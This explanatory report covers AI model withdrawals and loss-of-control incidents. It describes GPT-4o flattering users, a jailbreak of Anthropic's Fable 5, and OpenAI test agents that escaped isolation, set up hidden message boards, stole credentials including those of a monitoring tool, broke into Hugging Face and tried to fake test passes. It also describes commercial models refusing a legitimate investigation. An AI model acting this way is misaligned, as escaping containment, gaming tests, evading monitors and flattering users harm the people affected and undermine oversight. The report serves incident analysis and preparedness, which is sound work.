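OpenAI released the update between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had seen that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which eased much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could move quickly because it still had the old version and controlled every computer that ran the new one. Few users had a reason to object, since the update was only three days old.

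The rollback could not undo advice people had already received. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from those days, including one in which ChatGPT praised a person who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI estimated at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare bad reply could have reached many of them. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told affected users about the problem and noted that no outsider had been able to verify the fix.

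OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future launches, to block a release for bad behaviour even when other measurements looked good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

### August 2025: users get GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected strongly, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its eagerness to please. They also had a practical complaint, since GPT-5's launch was "troubled", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

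OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. A longer transition helps with the first problem but does little for a person who misses the model's company. OpenAI therefore gave later models more personality and let users choose a style such as "Friendly".

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the decision. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which would be 300,000 people if 300 million used ChatGPT that day. The figure may understate demand, because only paying subscribers could select older models, and OpenAI did not say what share of them chose GPT-4o.

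Even then the withdrawal was partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still build products on GPT-4o through the company's programming interface. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to some earlier models for organisations whose routines depend on an older model.

OpenAI was technically able to ignore the protest, and users could only complain or cancel their subscriptions. But the August removal was part of a product launch, and OpenAI's account of it mentions no danger from GPT-4o, so the company had little reason to resist. The episode therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would have reversed a removal made for safety reasons.

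GPT-4o's withdrawal does show how users' attachment to a model could get in the way of removing it. The people a flattering model harms may be the ones who like it most, so a company can't count on them to ask for its withdrawal, and some may campaign to keep it. Dependence also slows an orderly withdrawal. OpenAI needed six months to build replacements that people would accept and wait for most of them to switch. A company facing an emergency would not have that long, so it would need a substitute ready in advance.

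### June 2026: Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5 to a smaller group, mainly organisations that protect important software. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra filters to keep the public from using the model's advanced hacking abilities. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses, but the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

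Anthropic had told US officials about the launch several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, adds that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved it for launch.

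Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak and told Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reported that at least five other companies had contacted officials.

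| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5's return to a group of US organisations |
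| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or working for Anthropic. It did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and breaking the order could have brought criminal penalties. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

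### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House official in charge of AI policy, gave the government's account on X. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another official, who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

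Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by law. Amodei had published a proposal for such a power two days before the directive.

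The two accounts are mostly compatible, although Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that both could not be true. Anthropic may have heard a spoken description of the problem, judged it minor and refused to withdraw the model. The accounts do conflict about the warning Anthropic received. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while a source at Anthropic said the 1 p.m. call came with no details of the threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access while it investigated. Anthropic could have done that without admitting that the jailbreak was serious, but it could not have fixed the jailbreak in 90 minutes. Security experts told the Financial Times that this kind of fix takes weeks.

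The published evidence favours Anthropic on how serious this jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models had found the same weaknesses as Fable. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. The government published no technical case of its own.

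Officials may still have had a reasonable wider concern that if a friendly company could get past the filters within days of launch, a hostile one might later find a more dangerous way through.

Officials also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable's launch. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

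Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the two. The order did not cover OpenAI's models, although The Irish Times described their abilities as comparable. One official said this was because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

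### The legal basis and the process

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

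Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the law supported it. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses connected with certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain what military use the models made possible.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and Fable's users get answers but never see the model's weights. The government might respond that a rival could ask millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because giving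 a foreigner a finished computer program doesn't count as this kind of export, even though an expert can laboriously work out much of the original code from it.

Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is plausible. Export control rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But the directive covered every answer, not just dangerous ones. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Fable's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

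Others objected on free speech grounds. EFF, a digital rights group, compared the directive to the controls on encryption software that it had fought in the 1990s, when courts recognised computer code as protected speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June, a week before the Commerce Department lifted it.

Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know how officials had reached the decision. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), asked twelve questions, including whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. "It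 wasn't based on a phone call," he said, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said the department's own AI testing centre had assessed the risk. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre had tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong".

### Allied governments

The order cut off countries that were supposed to be helping the United States defend against cyberattacks. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency only days earlier. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the MP Al Carns as saying that British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost Fable. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security.

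Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the shutdown but told reporters that countries would be at fault if they did not learn from it and find other suppliers (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Within days of the shutdown, on 16 June, France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that his country would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral (Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*). The order was probably not the only reason for the decision, since European governments were already trying to reduce their dependence on American technology.

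Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to an inconsistency in US policy. The government made Anthropic cut off an AI system that allied governments relied on, even though it had issued a memorandum earlier that month meant to ensure that no company could do this to American forces.

The immediate harm to Europe was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that most businesses could use GPT-5.5 or an open model instead, and that European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. The loss of trust may last longer than the loss of access, although the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that years of joint operations had kept trust strong between the two sides' security specialists. Within a week, more than 100 American and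 allied cybersecurity experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

### The case for stopping first

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless, a lawyer who advises on export controls, defends the speed of the order. Loveless argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking tools, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. The company can switch a model back on after a false alarm, but nobody can recall an attack method once criminals have it.

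The strength of this argument depends on how much harm the shutdown prevents. As an invented example, suppose a jailbreak has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage before experts understand it. The expected damage is $200 million, which would justify up to ten days of a shutdown that costs $20 million a day. But if attackers could do 90% of that damage with rival models, the shutdown would prevent only $20 million of expected damage and justify only one day. This is why Anthropic's comparison with other models mattered so much.

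Officials did not need to settle that question before acting on 12 June. But Anthropic had already made the comparison by then, and officials could have checked it soon afterwards. Loveless's argument therefore supports a pause of a few days better than one of more than two weeks. A short deadline for an independent review would have kept most of the benefit of acting early and given Anthropic and its customers some idea of when the shutdown would end.

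### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Ten days later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer.

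Anthropic's fix was a new filter, and the company described no change to the underlying model. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the product less useful.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
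- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in exchange for promises to look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity.

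Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. A shared score could help companies and officials avoid another argument like the one in June, but it would not bind the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

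### How the withdrawals compare

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-4o itself, August 2025 to February 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act alone | OpenAI | OpenAI, although it gave way to protest the first time | The Commerce Department could give the order, and Anthropic could carry it out |
| Time taken | About 24 hours for the full rollback | Six months from the first removal to the last | Less than 5 hours from directive to shutdown, then 18 days until the controls ended |
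| Who was harmed | People who received bad advice before the rollback | People who relied on the model or were attached to it | Customers worldwide, including security teams, and Anthropic |
| What the stop could not reach | Advice that people had already acted on | Products that developers had built on GPT-4o | Rival models with similar abilities |

Central control let both companies act within a day, but left users no way to refuse. Miners who disliked Ethereum's fork could keep the old chain running, while a Fable customer who thought the government was wrong could only wait or use something else.

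The disruption was limited because customers had used Fable for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. GPT-4o had been in use for about 15 months when OpenAI first removed it. Some Fable customers were still exposed because their software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model. If the government had issued the same order a year later, far more companies would have had to rebuild their systems.

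Security Affairs reported that organisations that had used Fable or Mythos for security work went back to older Claude models or switched to GPT-5.5. Attackers could do the same. The directive could stop Anthropic from serving its models, but it did not apply to other companies' models, and no American official could withdraw Chinese models that people had already downloaded.

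## AI agents outside their operator's control: the July 2026 break-in and plans for worse

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in under five hours because it knew which model to stop and where it was running. OpenAI lacked that knowledge in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI took another week to discover they were its own. But both companies could still disconnect machines, rebuild them and talk to each other. Researchers at RAND have studied worse cases, in which AI agents have spread across the world and no operator can switch them off.

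### An alert three weeks before the shutdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and they learned to use it to leave one another notes and reach the internet.

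OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice, according to the technical report the company published in August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI built a new copy, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

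The repair worked for about a day. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon they started a new message board by a different method. OpenAI had restored the service to a clean state, but it had not restored the main model, which it had trained while the first board was active. Part of the flaw was probably a habit the model had learned, and rebuilding the service could not remove it.

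In Anthropic's safety argument, monitors detect a misbehaving model and the company then contains the damage. At OpenAI, a monitor issued an alert two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face, but containment failed because the people who looked into the alert let the test continue. Their mistake is understandable, because suspicious behaviour is easy to dismiss in a test where hacking is the task.

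### Who noticed and who stopped it

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff investigate an alert and let the test run |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives agents confidential data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents take their last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
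| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The companies realise that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools detected signs of the attack, but Hugging Face did not connect them or raise their priority in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools that sort security alerts with eventually making the connection. The company did not give the hour it noticed the attack, so how long it then took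 to cut access is unknown.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board.

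Agents usually started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the break-in as a search for answers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fake a pass. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on a test, which is much easier to contain than an AI trying to stay out of human control.

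The attack may not have ended only because Hugging Face cut access. Many of the agents' runs had already finished early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. If they had continued, Hugging Face would have faced more agents the next day.

By 16 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who was running them. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The answer came only on 20 July, after OpenAI found some stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

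OpenAI had found those credentials while investigating a separate attack on its own systems. Its staff began shutdowns 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Some of these agents used a different internal model and regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. The earlier agents had left it after OpenAI's repair at the start of the month, which had failed to stop them.

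Hugging Face could cut its network without OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI could stop a test without anyone's. The companies needed each other only to work out what had happened. They could still communicate, but perhaps not privately, because agents had obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's workplace chat. A response team using that chat would have risked revealing its plans to the attackers.

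### What the companies rebuilt and what they could not undo

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, replaced credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, says the job was so large because the agents had scattered pieces of code from hacking tests across the company's machines. Staff struggled to tell these from code that could do real harm, so they rebuilt any machine they were unsure about.

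OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It also began rebuilding the affected cluster, along with its database and storage, and removed the shared software service from that part of its research systems.

To investigate the break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, where no other company could withdraw it during an emergency.

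Companies can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but they have no similar fix for a copied file. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and got into five datasets of solutions to hacking tests. They also put some private data in public storage areas. The companies could delete those copies, but not any that strangers had already downloaded. No such downloads are known, and Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

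After the break-in, OpenAI also paused the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. It had trained this model to work persistently on long tasks and had never planned to release it. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models and had locked away the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which was still in light use. OpenAI had legal and technical control of every copy, but still took nine days after learning of the models' role to find the last one. It allows models to return only for particular uses, with restricted network access, monitoring and review.

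OpenAI has since reversed the default that failed on 27 June. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert, and has promised to specify who may decide to pause work, isolate systems and restore them. Carlucci and colleagues had found no such person named in developers' public documents. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That alone might not have been enough, since the company already had two weeks' warning from the June alert.

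### Outside scrutiny and California's lawsuit

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand full transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded the company's response and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the powers of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

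A court may be able to obtain more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI has blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The alerts in May and June make that explanation harder to accept, although knowing that agents were misusing an internal service is different from expecting them to break into another company.

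In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators described the incident as a major warning shot, and possibly the last. The circumstances made it easier to respond, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopping the test stopped them.

### Robot Insurgency: choosing a response before knowing the attacker

RAND has run an exercise simulating a crisis whose source can no longer be stopped. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend what the United States should do.

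In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had acted without human direction. The agents had spread around the world, were taking over factories, and had not communicated with anyone.

The players could not settle on a response to the first attack without a theory of who had launched it:

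- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

Attribution therefore determined whose agreement the players needed. A wrong guess would also be hard to correct, because a government that had just mobilised against China would struggle to get China's help a few days later. The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Similarly, Hugging Face cut network access in July before it knew whose agents it was fighting.

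The exercise may have made attribution too easy, because the organisers gave players the answer after a week. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face also took about a week to identify the source, even though the attackers' owner had detailed records and wanted to help. A state suspected of an attack would have reasons to withhold its records, and might not be believed if it shared them.

Communication was the other difficulty. Players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government does not own most of these systems, so it would have to reach the companies that do, at short notice and over networks the attackers might control. Players therefore asked for secure channels and backup systems. In two sessions they also discussed how to prevent panic and how the public might protect itself. Once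 they knew they were facing an AI, they wanted experts who could work out its intentions and how to talk to it.

The sessions are mainly useful as evidence of what informed people would need to know. Smith and colleagues did not measure how long decisions took, and two hours of discussion cannot show how fast a real government would move. Many players doubted that any response would work once agents had spread as far as they did in the second half.

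### Three ways to attack an AI that has spread worldwide

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes that a rogue AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three responses that the United States could in theory begin alone and at short notice. He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

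The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads far above the ground, releasing a burst of energy that would create damaging voltages in wires and electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce that to 50 volts. Large data centres may have similar protection, so the pulse could wreck the power lines that people depend on without disabling the computers that run the AI.

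It would also take many warheads. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a field of more than three quarters of its maximum strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Fewer would be enough if data centres were the only targets. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. An AI could restore itself from backups during those gaps.

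Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The United States could launch the attack alone, but it would have to convince them beforehand that its target was an AI. The attack would also damage the telecommunications that everyone would need afterwards.

The second option is a global internet shutdown. One method is to interfere with routing, the system that directs traffic between networks. Another is to disrupt the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. That would cut most people off from most sites, but a program that had stored the addresses could keep using them. People could also disconnect cables and other equipment. A complete shutdown would be extremely difficult, though, because the internet has many alternative routes and operators in many countries.

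Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to work together. It would not delete them, and those on machines with power could keep running. The shutdown would also severely disrupt essential services and cut off the people managing the shutdown. They would need to agree when to reconnect and check first that each network was clean, because one surviving copy could start the problem again.

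The third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and compete with it for computing resources, while "hunter/killer" programs would search for its copies and disable them. This is the most selective of the three options and could leave communications working. However, it is speculative and might fail against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of the new AI too. The software would also enter computers belonging to other people and governments, who might reasonably treat it as another attack.

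| Option | Whose cooperation it would need in practice | Could people still communicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Other nuclear powers, which would have to hold back from retaliating | Poorly, in the areas affected |
| Internet shutdown | Network operators and governments in many countries | Only over channels that do not use the internet |
| Specialised AI | Owners of the computers it enters, unless it enters without permission | Probably, if the AI works as intended |

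Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He therefore gives priority to preventing such a spread and to coordination between countries before a crisis. His argument for early coordination is persuasive because all three options depend on cooperation that would be hardest to get after the emergency began.

### Circuit-breakers and resilience

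Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". A fast response still has value in the first case, but no later response can help in the second, so he calls for immediate investment in resilience to reduce the number of ways an AI could attack.

Circuit-breakers belong to the second situation. They cut off a system when it crosses a limit. OpenAI's plan to end tests when nobody answers an alert is an example within one company. Nobody has to find and persuade the right people during an emergency, because those people have agreed on the conditions in advance.

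One objection is that automatic breakers would trip too often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breaker checks 1,000 data centres every hour and wrongly trips once in a million checks. That is 8.76 million checks and about nine false shutdowns a year. Operators could require a second, independent detector to agree. If it wrongly confirms one in 1,000 false trips, there would be less than one false shutdown a century. But if each detector recognises 90% of real emergencies, both will recognise only 81%. Operators who have experienced false shutdowns may also weaken the breaker or switch it off.

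An attacker could also trigger a breaker deliberately to shut down a hospital's systems, or disable it before doing anything that would trip it. The credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool that agents stole in July could help an attacker disable a breaker. A breaker in one company's data centre wouldn't stop copies of an agent in another's, so a worldwide system would need rival companies and governments to accept the same limits and let someone check that the breakers work.

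Resilience requires less agreement, since a water company can install manual controls without asking anyone. It also helps against human attackers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI would work whether the AI was acting for itself, for a hostile state or for a company trying to seize power. With such defences, even open models would no longer threaten human survival.

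Defence is difficult because people would have so much to defend. At Hugging Face, agents gained control of several groups of machines partly because someone had mistakenly given a shared account too much access, noze reports. Many organisations have errors like that, and an attacker needs to find only one that gives useful access. Manual backups are also expensive, because a company has to keep equipment and trained staff that it may never use. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI is becoming part of essential services. A company that has replaced its control-room staff with AI would have to hire and train people again before it could run its pumps by hand.

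## December 2026: blockchains prepare for broken signatures

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, without specifying which. Bitcoin and Ethereum rely on cryptography to distinguish an owner's payment from a thief's. If it failed, the ledger would not show which payments were thefts, so users could not work out what to reverse. They therefore have to agree on a repair before an attack, without knowing when one might come.

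### Why a forged signature looks valid

A bitcoin owner holds a private key, a very large secret number. Wallet software uses it to calculate a public key that anyone may see. To make a payment, the software combines the private key with the payment details to produce a digital signature. Other computers use the public key to check that the signer knew the private key and that nobody has changed the payment since.

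In Bitcoin's newer signature method, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is *Q* = *dG*. Here *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and *dG* means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's own rule for addition. Calculating *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but working back from *Q* to *d* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the standard method. To sign a payment, the software picks a new random number *k* and calculates:

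- *R* = *kG*
- *e*, a short fingerprint of *R*, *Q* and the payment, which changes if any of them changes
- *s* = *k* + *ed*

The signature consists of *R* and *s*. Anyone can check that *sG* = *R* + *eQ*, which holds because (*k* + *ed*)*G* = *kG* + *e*(*dG*).

A thief who worked out *d* could calculate *s* in the same way, and the signature would pass because the check shows only that the signer knew *d*. The victim could not prove ownership by signing a message, since the thief could sign one too. Rewinding the ledger would return the coins to the same broken keys, and the thief could take them again.

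### What the companies and agencies have disclosed

Two sets of discoveries became public within three days, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main standards meant to replace today's methods. The new methods are called post-quantum because cryptographers expect them to withstand quantum computers, which could solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers.

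The attack in Anthropic's papers would need a quantum computer and is not practical today. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

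Anthropic and OpenAI announced the second set of discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Each company said its tests of unreleased models had shown that some cryptographic methods now used online are weaker than people had thought. Because the flaws are mathematical, correcting a programming error will not remove them. The companies said the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

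On 2 December, three US agencies said jointly that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both assessments can be true, because military secrets attract better-funded attackers than most bank accounts do and may have to stay secret for decades.

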